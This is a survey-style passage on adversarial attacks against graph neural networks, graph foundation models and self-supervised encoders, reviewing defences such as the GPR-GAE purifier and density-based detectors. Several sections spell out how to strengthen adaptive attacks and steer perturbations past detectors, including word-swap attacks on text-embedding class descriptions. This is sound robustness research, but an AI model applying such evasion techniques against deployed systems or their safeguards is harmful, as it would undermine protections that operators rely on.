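Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran white-box attacks as well as transferred and random ones in *Less is More*. On Photo, a network linking products that people often buy together, Res-GRACE, a contrastive method designed for robustness, kept at least 85% accuracy under all four black-box attacks, but white-box PR-BCD reduced its accuracy to 40.7%. SDMG stayed near 90% under several of the black-box attacks but fell to 3.1% under white-box PGD. These gaps overstate the effect of white-box access, because the white-box attacks also changed node features, while the black-box attacks changed only edges.

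Zhao and colleagues' model, GCN-MLP, did much better, falling from 93.4% on clean data to 90.6% under PGD and 75.4% under PR-BCD. This is plausibly because it averages the output of a GCN with that of a network that uses only each node's own features, so edge changes can't affect part of the representation. However, the model also makes less use of the graph, and on clean Cora data it scored 77.3%, about 7 points below the best contrastive method. The large gap between PGD and PR-BCD on Photo suggests that at least one of the two attacks was far from the worst case. Neither was designed for a model with a second path that doesn't use edges, and an attacker who knew about that path could use more of the budget to change features.

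## A self-supervised graph purifier tested by its own authors

A contrastive encoder has to resist attacks and describe the nodes at the same time. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, split these tasks between two networks. One, a purifier called GPR-GAE, is trained without labels to restore the original graph. The other is an ordinary classifier that runs on the restored graph. Lee and Park also attacked the two networks together, which few designers of graph defences do, and most of the purifier's gain remained. It is still unclear how hard they tried to break the defence.

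### How the purifier works

GPR-GAE learns by undoing random damage. In each round of training, Lee and Park take the clean training graph and change it in three ways:

1. They add random edges, one and a half times as many as the graph already has.
2. They hide 20% of the real edges and 20% of the added ones.
3. They give each remaining edge a random weight, with the largest up to three times the smallest.

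About 60% of the edges in the damaged graph are then false. The purifier is an auto-encoder, a network that turns its input into an internal representation and rebuilds the input from it. It first describes each node with eight filters, numbered $k=0$ to 7:

$$H_k=\sum_{m=0}^{k}\gamma_{k,m}\,\tilde A^m XW .$$

$XW$ is a learned transformation of the node features, and multiplying it by $\tilde A^m$, the $m$th power of the rescaled adjacency matrix, collects information from $m$ steps away. The coefficients $\gamma_{k,m}$ are learned and can be negative, so a filter can subtract the features of a node's neighbours instead of adding them. This helps because an ordinary GCN makes the two nodes joined by an adversarial edge look alike, so the edge is harder to tell from a genuine one. Filter 0 uses no edges, so an attacker who can change only edges cannot affect it.

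A small network then reads the descriptions of two nodes and gives the edge between them a score $\hat A_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\log(1-\hat A_{ij})+\frac{1}{|\mathcal E_{\text{inj}}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E_{\text{inj}}}\log\hat A_{ij},$$

where $\mathcal E$ contains the real edges and $\mathcal E_{\text{inj}}$ the injected ones. The loss falls as real edges score closer to 1 and injected edges closer to 0. A smaller second term makes the score the same whichever node comes first.

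When a new graph arrives, the purifier updates its edge weights in steps:

$$A^{(t+1)}=A^{(t)}+\alpha\big(\hat A^{(t)}-A^{(t)}\big).$$

Lee and Park set $\alpha=1$, so the scores replace the old weights. The purifier then scores the reweighted graph again, for at most five steps, and stops early if the weights barely change. The final weights go to the classifier without rounding, so a suspicious edge usually stays in the graph with a low weight.

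The purifier trains on random damage, which leaves the same gap as in contrastive training. Two papers picked at random from Cora usually belong to different fields, so most injected edges are easy to spot, but an attacker can look for the rare false edge that resembles a real citation. Lee and Park chose random damage so that the purifier would learn from a wide range of perturbed graphs. Adversarial training usually uses a small perturbation budget because heavy perturbations lower clean accuracy, but a separate purifier can train on heavy damage without affecting the classifier.

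### Attacking the purifier and classifier together

Jaccard-GCN either keeps an edge or deletes it, so a tiny change in the input usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. GPR-GAE has no such break. Each step is a smooth function of the edge weights, and so is the classifier. With five steps and $\alpha=1$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{A^{(0)}}\ell=J_0^\top J_1^\top J_2^\top J_3^\top J_4^\top\,\nabla_{A^{(5)}}\ell .$$

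$J_t$ contains the derivatives of the purifier's output at step $t$ with respect to its input, and $\ell$ is the attacker's loss. An attacker can therefore look for edges that still cause errors after purification. Lee and Park searched for such edges with PR-BCD, the block-by-block form of PGD that Guerranti and colleagues also used.

They also used a version with a local limit, LR-BCD, which comes from *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023). PR-BCD limits only the total number of changes, so it can attach ten new edges to a paper that had one, and the paper's correct label may then no longer be clear. LR-BCD adds a limit for every node $i$:

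$$\sum_j|\tilde A_{ij}-A_{ij}|\le\Delta_i ,$$

with $\Delta_i$ in proportion to the number of neighbours the node has. Lee and Park regard this as the more realistic attack.

The budget $\epsilon$ is a share of the edges around the test nodes. These nodes make up a tenth of Cora, so $\epsilon=0.5$ allows about 260 edge changes, or roughly 5% of all edges. The table shows accuracy on Cora in percent. GPRGNN, the most robust of the adversarially trained models, is a classifier with one learned filter of the kind GPR-GAE uses.

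| Model | Clean | PR-BCD, 0.1 | PR-BCD, 0.25 | PR-BCD, 0.5 | LR-BCD, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 | 40.5 |
| GCN with purifier | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 72.5 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 77.4 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 | 59.1 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 | 62.8 |
| GPRGNN with purifier | 81.6 | 77.0 | 70.6 | 64.2 | 75.6 |

At the largest budget, the purifier more than doubles the GCN's accuracy under attack. It also beats adversarial training by 15.7 points, but that somewhat overstates its advantage, because the adversarially trained model was trained on attacks with a budget of only 0.2. At budgets of 0.1 and 0.25, the lead is 9.0 and 9.5 points. These are still large gains for a defence that barely reduces clean accuracy in these tests. Lee and Park also plot adaptive results for Citeseer, Cora ML, Pubmed and Chameleon, where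 the purifier again beat adversarial training.

In *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested GPR-GAE against static attacks. Its accuracy on Cora was 66.1% on the clean graph and 65.2% after Metattack had changed 50% of the edges. The attack did little harm, but clean accuracy was 13 points lower than Lee and Park had found with a GCN, possibly because of differences in training or data splits. Xue and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on GPR-GAE.

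### How strong the test was

Lee and Park tuned the attack separately for the purifier and for the other defences, comparing eight losses and three block sizes. The plain margin loss did the most damage to the purifier. The flattened margin, which Mujkanovic and colleagues often preferred and which Lee and Park used on the other models, was weaker. One likely reason is that purification leaves many nodes classified by a wide margin, where the flattened loss has almost no gradient. Lee and Park would have overestimated the purifier's robustness if they had used the flattened margin against it too.

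Accuracy also fell steadily as the attack budget grew, and the purified GCN lost 18 points at the largest budget. An attack with useless gradients would normally do much less damage. But these results don't show how close the search came to the worst case, and several details leave room for doubt.

Lee and Park do not say in the paper whether gradients passed through all five purification steps, and they mention no random restarts. The attacks ran for 400 steps, with 100 more for PR-BCD at a falling step size. On Cora, they used blocks of 10,000 of the roughly 3.7 million node pairs. Even if the search had replaced its whole block at each of the 400 steps, it would have considered each pair only about once on average.

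PR-BCD can also fall well short of the strongest possible attack on simpler models. LR-BCD has the same limits as PR-BCD plus one more, so a perfect PR-BCD search would do at least as much harm. But PR-BCD did less harm on GAT, a graph network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. At a budget of 0.25, accuracy was 36.2% under PR-BCD and 29.5% under LR-BCD. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* had already reported a similar reversal for GAT. The purified models show no clear reversal, but a search that underestimates the possible accuracy loss by at least 6.7 points on an undefended network could also underestimate it on a defended one.

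There is also a mathematical reason to check the gradients. Lee and Park prove that the repeated steps settle on a stable graph if the purifier is a contraction, a function that brings any two inputs closer together. They estimated how strongly it contracts using 100 pairs of versions of the test graph, made by adding random edges. On Cora, one step shrank the distance between the two versions in a pair to at most 40% of its original size. If that held for all perturbations, five steps would shrink it to at most about 1%, since $0.4^5\approx0.01$. An attack could then have hardly any effect, unless the classifier were extremely sensitive to tiny changes in edge weights.

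But PR-BCD did have an effect, so the edges it chose probably don't shrink like random ones. The largest value among 100 random pairs is only a lower bound on the worst value. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the stable graph is the clean one.

In the directions where the purifier contracts, it also shrinks the attacker's gradient, by as much as a factor of 100 over five steps. An attacker could compensate by taking larger steps. Lee and Park tuned the loss and the block size, but they report the same step-size setting for every defence.

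Both of their adaptive attacks belong to one family. They ruled out ordinary PGD because it needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, and computing these through the purifier was impractical even on Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes. For the same reason, they tested OGB-arXiv only with a transfer attack. They suggest that this difficulty "could be seen as an advantage". It is an advantage in practice, but it makes robustness harder to measure without making the model more robust. An attacker can save memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. On OGB-arXiv, even the transfer attack reduced the purified GCN's accuracy from 69.1% to 42.3% at the largest budget, where the GCN without the purifier scored 33.1%.

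### What an independent attack would have to try

An outside tester should first check whether more purification steps weaken the gradient, by running the search through one, two and five steps with a separately tuned step size for each. Restarting the search and using larger blocks would show how much the result depends on chance.

The attack's gradient may also be a poor guide to which edges to add. During the search, PR-BCD gives each candidate edge a flip probability, which may be as small as 0.01, and the purifier then replaces the edge's weight with a score. Unless the attack code corrects for this, a candidate with a flip probability of 0.01 could reach the classifier with nearly the same weight as a fully added edge. The tester could multiply each score by the flip probability during the search, then measure accuracy with the unmodified purifier. This resembles the fixed weights that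 Mujkanovic and colleagues used against SVD-GCN.

An attacker can also use the purifier's scores. GPR-GAE predicts which edges look real, so they can list absent edges that it scores highly and search that list for edges that join different classes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a similar idea against Defense-GAN.

An attack that deletes edges is worth testing separately. Lee and Park calculate that the purifier's computation grows with the number of edges, not the number of node pairs, so it apparently scores only the edges it receives. If so, it can weaken a false edge but can't restore a missing one. Deletions played a larger part in the best attacks on GNNGuard than in those on the GCN, and the same could be true for this purifier.

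A greedy search that targets one node at a time and tries each change on the complete system, without gradients, would avoid most of these problems. It is slow, but a few dozen target nodes would be enough to show whether PR-BCD had missed easy errors.

### Rivals scored only by transfer

Lee and Park did not run adaptive attacks on the other purifiers. They explain that Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and GOOD-AT are not differentiable and that each would need its own attack. Instead, they ran PR-BCD on an ordinary GCN and passed the perturbed graphs to every defence, including their own. These are the accuracies in percent:

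| Model | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, 0.5 | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5 | 25.3 | 75.1 | 24.1 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 69.8 | 40.6 | 74.3 | 36.0 |
| SVD-GCN | 66.7 | 46.7 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 68.9 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 71.2 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 72.0 |

SVD-GCN's apparently good result on Pubmed, 61.4%, mostly reflects how many of the transferred edges its low-rank filter happened to remove. Three years earlier, an attack designed for SVD-GCN had reduced it to 9% on Cora ML. The graphs and budgets differ, but there is no reason to expect the filter's weakness to disappear on Pubmed. Lee and Park cite the study that broke SVD-GCN and describe such filters as highly vulnerable to carefully designed attacks.

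The missing comparison matters most for GOOD-AT, which is only 3.1 points behind GPR-GAE on Pubmed. *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) built GOOD-AT from detectors, small networks trained to tell original edges from those that PGD adds when attacking a trained GCN. Lee and Park used 20 detectors, each trained on different adversarial edges, and removed an edge if any detector flagged it.

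GOOD-AT's designers had already built adaptive attacks against it. Across more than 25,000 perturbed graphs, they reported good robustness and a trade-off between how much harm an attack does and how easy it is to defend against. Lee and Park could have started from those attacks. Transfer results alone can't establish that GPR-GAE is the better purifier, though it may well be. The comparison with adversarial training on Cora is better evidence because the attacker there used every model's gradients.

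### What three recent defences call adaptive

Xue and colleagues, *RGDM* and *GPromptShield* all report that a graph defence withstood adaptive attacks, but they use "adaptive" for quite different tests. The first row gives Lee and Park's test for comparison.

| Defence | What the attacker knows | What the attack differentiates through | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPR-GAE | Purifier and classifier | Purifier and classifier, with the number of steps unstated | A large gain against one family of attacks |
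| ProGAP (Xue and colleagues) | Everything, according to the threat model | Unstated | Little about the worst case |
| RGDM | Generator, edge filter and classifier | A stand-in classifier's training and, in one version, the edge filter | A small gain at one budget |
| GPromptShield | Four other defences | Those defences | Success on a minimum test |

ProGAP, a method by Xue and colleagues, trains an edge detector on one graph and reuses it on others. The detector scores each edge using a GCN's representations of the two nodes and the similarity of their features, and ProGAP deletes edges that score below a threshold. To adapt the detector to a new graph, ProGAP learns two *prompts*, small vectors that it adds to the features of nodes likely to be vulnerable, such as those with few neighbours.

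Xue and colleagues describe an attacker with full access to the detector, the prompts and the classifier, but they give no budget for their adaptive test and don't explain how a gradient gets past the threshold. They also introduce the experiment as using attacks aimed at classical defences, which suggests that the attacker may not have targeted ProGAP.

The adaptive evasion attack barely affected the undefended GCN on PubMed, reducing its accuracy from 84.0% on the clean graph to 82.4%. Metattack at 25%, one of their static attacks, reduced it to 70.5%. ProGAP kept 84.0% under the adaptive attack, but that is weak evidence that the defence works, since the attack did little even to an undefended network. The Cora result is more informative, with 71.5% for ProGAP and 59.0% for the GCN.

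RGDM's adaptive attacker runs Metattack on the graph after RGDM has enlarged it. A second version also takes gradients through the filter that chooses which edges the generator learns from. The filter makes yes-or-no decisions, so the attack approximates its gradient, as in BPDA. On Cora, RGDM's lead over SG-GSR, the robust network it was added to, was 3.0 points under the first version and 2.4 under the second. The lead shrank on all four datasets when the attack included the filter, which is a reason to expect a more complete attack to shrink it further.

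Neither version takes gradients through the diffusion model that generates the new nodes, and *RGDM* acknowledges that knowing this model is not the same as differentiating through it. The attacker also changes the graph only after generation has finished. Poisoning the original graph to mislead the generator would be a more demanding test.

SG-GSR scored 3.0 points lower on Cora under the first adaptive attack than under standard Metattack, but SG-GSR combined with RGDM scored only 1.3 points lower. This is also odd, because an attack built for RGDM should hurt the combination more. One possible reason is that the attacker was allowed the same number of changes on a larger graph. RGDM's small gains may be real, but these attacks were probably not the best available against it.

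GPromptShield protects prompts for encoders pretrained without labels, including ones trained with GraphCL. For its adaptive test, *GPromptShield* uses the published graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had perturbed to defeat SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. Those attacks were adaptive against those four models, but they are transfer attacks against GPromptShield because the attacker knew nothing about its prompts or underlying encoder.

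The results are good for a test of that kind. On Cora ML, with ten labelled nodes per class and an encoder trained to fill in masked features, the better of GPromptShield's two strategies was 72.4% accurate on the clean graph and 65.9% to 68.1% accurate on the four sets of perturbed graphs. GPF-plus, an ordinary prompt method, fell from 71.2% to between 38.2% and 54.0%. The better strategy trains its prompts partly on labels guessed by a network that ignores edges, so changed edges can't corrupt those guesses. A real adaptive attack would have to include the frozen encoder and the tuned prompts in its search.

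## Graph foundation models attacked through their shared representation

Most of the models discussed so far were trained on the same kind of graph they were tested on. A *graph foundation model* is a pretrained model for graphs from many fields, such as citation networks, online shops and social networks. These graphs don't share a format. A paper in Cora has 1,433 features, a paper in Citeseer has 3,703, and the nodes in a network of films and viewers may have none. The model therefore begins with a map $\Phi$ that turns every graph into the same kind of representation. A decoder $g$ then uses this representation to make the prediction $g(\Phi(x))$.

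In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) ran evasion attacks on six public graph foundation models. They argue that the shared representation $\Phi$ is a weak point for every field a model serves, because every graph must pass through it. For three of the six models, changes to the input made at least half of the correct predictions wrong on the worst-affected dataset.

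### Six models, three of them self-supervised

Three of the models learned from unlabelled graphs. OpenGraph (Xia, Kao and Huang, 2024) learned to predict hidden edges from the remaining ones, using graphs generated with a language model. It compresses the adjacency matrix with a singular value decomposition, the operation that SVD-GCN uses as a filter, and passes the result to a transformer. To classify a node, it predicts a link between that node and an extra node that represents a class.

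*AnyGraph* (Xia and Huang, 2024) also learns to predict edges. It compresses the adjacency matrix and the node features, then sends each graph to whichever of several small networks predicts its edges best. *GFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents a node by the tree of neighbours that message passing visits. It replaces each tree's embedding with the nearest entry, or token, in a learned codebook. During pretraining, it learns to reconstruct the tree's features and connections from that token. GFT uses labels only when it is fine-tuned for a task.

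The other three models needed labels from the start:

- GraphAny, from Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs*, fits several linear classifiers to the labelled nodes of each new graph by solving an equation. It learns only how to weight their predictions, and one version learned this from a single graph with 120 labelled nodes.
- OFA, from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *One for All*, encodes text descriptions of nodes with a language model and trains one graph network on labelled tasks from several fields.
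- ZeroG, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroG*, tunes a language model on labelled graphs and assigns each node to the class whose description is most similar to the node's text.

Kumar and Mishra replaced OFA's trained decoder with a simpler comparison of text embeddings, and ran ZeroG without the weight updates it learns from labelled graphs. Their results for these two models therefore reflect the underlying text embeddings more than the complete systems.

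### Changing an input and changing a representation

For an input attack, Kumar and Mishra took gradients of the classification loss through the decoder and the map together, and kept the changed input within a budget. They call such an attack *realizable* if it produces an input that the model accepts. They also ran attacks that skip $\Phi$ and add a vector $\epsilon$ to the representation itself. If no allowed input change $\delta$ moves the representation further than $\rho$, then

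$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(g(\Phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\ell\big(g(\Phi(x)+\epsilon),y\big).$$

The right side is an upper bound on the attacker's power, because there may be no graph whose representation is $\Phi(x)+\epsilon$. In practice, the computed value is only an estimate of this bound, because the search for $\epsilon$ can miss the maximum.

The table gives attack success as the relative drop in accuracy, written as a fraction. For AnyGraph, which predicts links, it is the relative drop in recall. The peak is the result on the dataset where the attack succeeded most, and the mean is over all the datasets tried on that model.

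| Model | Self-supervised pretraining | Input changed | Peak | Mean | Representation changed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | No | Node features | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ZeroG | No | Class descriptions | 0.69 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| OFA | No | Class descriptions | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| AnyGraph | Yes | Edges | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| OpenGraph | Yes | Edges | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| GFT | Yes | None available | – | – | 0.71 |

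All three models that lost at least half of their correct predictions needed labels from the start, and the other models did not. This is poor evidence that self-supervision protects a model, because the attacker changed features or text for those three models but edges for OpenGraph and AnyGraph. GFT has no entry for input attacks because Kumar and Mishra had no such attack to run on it.

Any classifier fails if its representation moves far enough, so the last column doesn't by itself show that these models are unusually fragile. For comparison, Kumar and Mishra attacked ordinary graph networks trained on single datasets. Attack success on those networks passed 50% when the representation had moved by 48% to 70% of its length. GraphAny and AnyGraph reached that point within the same range, at 62% and 56%, but OpenGraph reached it at 12%.

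To find out why, they trained a linear classifier on OpenGraph's representation of Cora. It failed at 4%, while OpenGraph's own decoder failed at 15%. The weakness therefore lies in the compressed representation, not in the transformer that processes it. The text embeddings of OFA and ZeroG failed at about 14%, and a simple classifier trained on OFA's embeddings failed at 13%. By the same reasoning, those embeddings are fragile too, although the researchers treat OpenGraph as the only such case.

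Mixing the two kinds of attack can also produce a spurious correlation. Across 29 model-dataset combinations, attacks seemed to succeed more where clean accuracy was closer to chance (rank correlation −0.53). When Kumar and Mishra kept only the realizable attacks, the correlation was 0.01.

They also tested whether one perturbation can harm several graphs. They computed a single vector on Cora and added it to the text embeddings of other graphs. An unrestricted vector removed 76% of the correct predictions on Cora but only 6% on PubMed, no more than a random vector did. When they confined the vector to 16 directions in the shared representation, it removed 51% on Cora and 22% on PubMed. So a perturbation can carry over through a shared representation, but the effect was modest, and PubMed, like Cora, is a citation network. On a graph from Reddit, another vector computed on Cora did no more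 harm than a random one.

### What the input attacks changed

The attack on GraphAny worked on every kind of graph tested. On Cora, changing about four features per node removed 52% of the correct predictions, while random changes of the same size removed at most 5%. Another version of the attack shifts every feature by up to 0.2. GraphAny accepts the shifted features, but no real paper could produce them because Cora's features record only whether a word occurs in a paper.

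The attack on ZeroG and OFA rewrites the class descriptions. It uses gradients to estimate which word swaps would raise the loss, runs the best candidates through the real text encoder, and keeps the most harmful one. It allows up to eight swaps per class, and the new description must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 to the old one. The attack is efficient because one swap affects every node's score for that class. However, class descriptions normally come from whoever runs the model, so this attacker needs more access than someone who can only write a node's text.

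The same attack on ZeroG had no effect on two social networks. A better search would probably not have helped, because changing the class embeddings directly removed at most 2% of the correct predictions on those networks.

*TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tested models that feed graph information into a large language model. Querying those models repeatedly took a lot of compute, so the benchmark computed its edge changes on a separate GCN. This made even PR-BCD, a white-box algorithm, a transfer attack. The text attacks did query the target, using only its predicted label, and one of them cut LLaGA's accuracy on Cora from 87.8% to 46.7%.

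### OpenGraph and the gradient that PGD could not follow

OpenGraph's low score in the table is partly the result of a weak attack. As Kumar and Mishra write it, its representation is

$$E=\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bar A^{\,l}\Big)\,\mathrm{LN}\big(U\sqrt\Sigma+V\sqrt\Sigma\big).$$

$\bar A$ is the rescaled adjacency matrix, $U$ and $V$ hold its singular vectors, $\Sigma$ holds its singular values, and $\mathrm{LN}$ rescales each row. Changing an edge alters the sum of powers, which spreads information along the edges, and also rotates the singular vectors. As with SVD-GCN, gradients through the decomposition are unreliable, so the PGD attack treated $U$ and $V$ as constants and used only the gradient through the sum of powers. In the test that isolated this problem, OpenGraph's accuracy rose slightly under attack.

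Kumar and Mishra recovered the missing part from a standard result about eigenvectors. If $q_k$ is an eigenvector of $\bar A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, a small change $d\bar A$ rotates it by

$$dq_k=\sum_{m\ne k}\frac{q_m^{\top}\,d\bar A\,q_k}{\lambda_k-\lambda_m}\,q_m .$$

This formula gives the effect of each possible edge change without differentiating through the decomposition routine. The rotation was seven times as large as the part PGD had followed. The attack combines the formula with the decoder's gradient to score every edge, then flips the edges with the highest scores. With a tenth of the edges changed, attack success was 0.15, compared with 0.03 for random flips.

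Doubling the budget raised it only to 0.16. The likely reason is that the denominator $\lambda_k-\lambda_m$ is so small, since neighbouring eigenvalues in OpenGraph's graphs typically differ by only about 0.0004. Two eigenvectors coupled by a change of 0.001 rotate by 0.6 degrees if their eigenvalues differ by 0.1, as the formula predicts. If the eigenvalues differ by 0.0004, the eigenvectors rotate by 39 degrees, but the formula predicts 143. Kumar and Mishra limit how small the denominators can get, which prevents absurd values but doesn't make the scores accurate.

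Many of these rotations are also harmless. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, the decomposition returns a different mixture of vectors each time it runs, but the decoder's answers stay the same. The decoder may have learned to ignore such differences because OpenGraph's training recomputes the decomposition every ten steps. An attack that selects edges for causing large rotations can therefore use its budget on edges that don't change the answers.

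Kumar and Mishra also computed Metattack and PGD on an ordinary two-layer GCN and passed the changed graphs to OpenGraph. They compared these transfer attacks with their standard spectral attack, the one behind OpenGraph's score of 0.30:

| Dataset, share of edges changed | Spectral attack on OpenGraph | Metattack from GCN | PGD from GCN | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 10% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
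| Cora, 20% | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Citeseer, 10% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Citeseer, 20% | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| PubMed, 10% | −0.01 | – | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| PubMed, 20% | 0.30 | – | 0.63 | 0.06 |

The attack tailored to OpenGraph did less harm than a transfer attack in every row, and less than random flips on Cora. The eigenvector attack isn't in this comparison, and Kumar and Mishra don't name the dataset they used to test it. But its scores of 0.15 and 0.16 are lower than the best transfer attack's scores on all three datasets at the same budgets.

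A plausible explanation is that the GCN has reliable gradients and shares a weakness with OpenGraph. An edge between papers from different fields mixes their information in any model that combines neighbours, including one that uses powers of $\bar A$. As with the image compressor Hyperprior, the attack with a poor gradient did less harm than a static one. Transferred PGD removed 63% of OpenGraph's correct predictions on PubMed, so if we count the strongest attack on each model, whether tailored or transferred, OpenGraph becomes a fourth model that loses more than half of its correct predictions.

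### Defences under static and adaptive attacks

Kumar and Mishra tried several defences and attacked each one both with and without taking the defence into account. All the attacks on GraphAny and GFT in this table change an internal representation directly.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | No defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny, standardization | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
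| GraphAny, smoothing | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| GFT, standardization | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| GFT, smoothing | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GFT, less weight on tokens | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

Standardization rescales the representation to a fixed average and spread. It cut the static attack's success on GraphAny from 0.38 to 0.11 and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. But the apparent gain in robustness came entirely from the static attack ignoring the defence. The rescaling is differentiable, so the adaptive attacker took gradients through it, and success returned to 0.39.

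Smoothing adds random noise to the representation many times and combines the predictions. It cut attack success on GraphAny to 0.19 under the static attack and 0.31 under an adaptive attack that averaged its gradient over 32 noise samples. Kumar and Mishra count this as a failure, but about a third of the apparent gain remained under the adaptive attack. GraphAny's accuracy under attack was about 55% with smoothing and 49% without it. An attack that used more noise samples might reduce that lead further.

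On GFT, smoothing made even the static attack more successful. GFT assigns each embedding to its nearest token, and the noise added by smoothing can change which token is nearest. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the noise must mainly harm embeddings that the attack has already moved. Kumar and Mishra had shown separately that token switches matter, since forcing GFT to keep its original tokens under attack restored its accuracy.

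They therefore tried giving the tokens less weight in the final prediction, which lowered static attack success from 0.49 to 0.32. GFT also classifies nodes by comparing their embeddings with a typical example of each class, and an adaptive attack on that comparison raised success to 0.77. The same kind of attack also reached 0.77 on GFT with no defence, so the 0.49 in the table understates how fragile the undefended model was. Standardization's 0.67 is lower than 0.77, which could reflect a small gain in robustness or a weaker attack.

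A low-rank filter on OpenGraph lowered accuracy under attack on Citeseer from about 52% to 39%. The filter seemed to help because attack success fell from 0.15 to 0.06. But attack success is measured as the drop relative to clean accuracy, so it doesn't count the filter's reduction of clean accuracy from 61% to 42%.

Kumar and Mishra tested the defences for GraphAny against an attack that altered only the distances between the linear classifiers' predictions, which GraphAny uses to weight those predictions. They did not test the defences against the feature attack that reached 0.98, which seems to work mainly by changing the predictions themselves.

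### Detecting attacked inputs

Detection worked better than repair. Kumar and Mishra fitted a density test to clean representations and flagged any representation that lay far from them. For GraphAny and GFT they used the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}C^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $C$ are the average and covariance of the clean representations. It measures how unusual $s$ is, allowing for directions in which clean data vary a lot. They scored the test by its AUC, the probability that a random attacked input looks more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

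The test had an AUC of 1.00 on both GraphAny and GFT against attacks that ignored it, and it caught every attacked input while flagging 5% of clean ones. The adaptive attacker added a penalty on the distance $d$ to steer the search towards perturbations that looked normal. A strong penalty could make $d$ unusually small, so Kumar and Mishra switched to a two-sided test that also flags such values.

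| Model | Penalty | Attack success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| GraphAny | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| GraphAny | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| GraphAny | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GFT | 0 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GFT | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| GFT | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| GFT | 5 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

The two-sided test held up better than any of the repairs. On GraphAny, the attacker could almost escape detection (an AUC of 0.54), but doing so cut the attack's success by two thirds, from 0.37 to 0.12. On GFT, no penalty brought the AUC below 0.87. A different attack, which moved GFT's embeddings towards the typical region of a wrong class, succeeded 66% of the time and largely evaded detectors built around classes or tokens, but the two-sided test still detected it with an AUC of 0.85.

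The adaptive attack was not fully adapted to the two-sided test. It made the distance as small as possible, but the test flags unusually small distances as well as large ones. An attacker who knew this would aim for a typical distance instead. On GraphAny, they could also try penalties between 0 and 0.005, where both attack success and AUC fall steeply. GFT's attack success rose from 0.48 to 0.58 when the first penalty was added, which suggests that the original search had not found the strongest attack.

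The test failed on ZeroG's text embedding. Its AUC was 0.66, and at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean inputs, it caught only 8% of attacked ones. Kumar and Mishra link this to the number of directions in which clean representations vary substantially, which is about 5 for GraphAny, 3 for GFT and 73 for ZeroG. If the data followed a normal distribution, the squared distance of clean inputs would average 3 in three dimensions, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and 73 in 73 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 12. An attack that adds 9 to the squared distance would stand out in the first case but fall within the usual variation in the second.

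ZeroG's AUC rose to 0.92 under the adaptive attack, but only because the penalty made the attack easier to notice. A real attacker would leave the penalty out, so the relevant AUC is 0.66.

These detection results are all for changes made directly to a representation. Kumar and Mishra report no detection results for the feature attack on GraphAny or the rewritten class descriptions, the attacks that require access only to the inputs.

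## Ordinary self-supervised image encoders attacked at the label and at the embedding

Like graph foundation models, self-supervised image encoders often provide one representation for many tasks. Most are ordinary, meaning that their pretraining includes cropped and recoloured images but no adversarial ones. Some researchers have still found them more robust than supervised networks. Certain encoders are more robust to tiny perturbations, but their advantage almost disappears with larger ones, and it shrinks when users retrain the whole encoder for a new task.

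### Rotation prediction added to adversarial training

An early argument for self-supervision came from a method that still needed labels. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a classifier on adversarial CIFAR-10 images and gave it a second head that learned to predict each image's rotation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). For an adversarial image $x'$ with label $y$, the training loss was

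$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x',y)+0.5\,L_{\mathrm{rot}}(x').$$

The rotation term needs no labels because the training program rotates the images itself. The hope was that a network would have to learn shapes to tell which way up an animal is, whereas texture alone may be enough to identify the animal.

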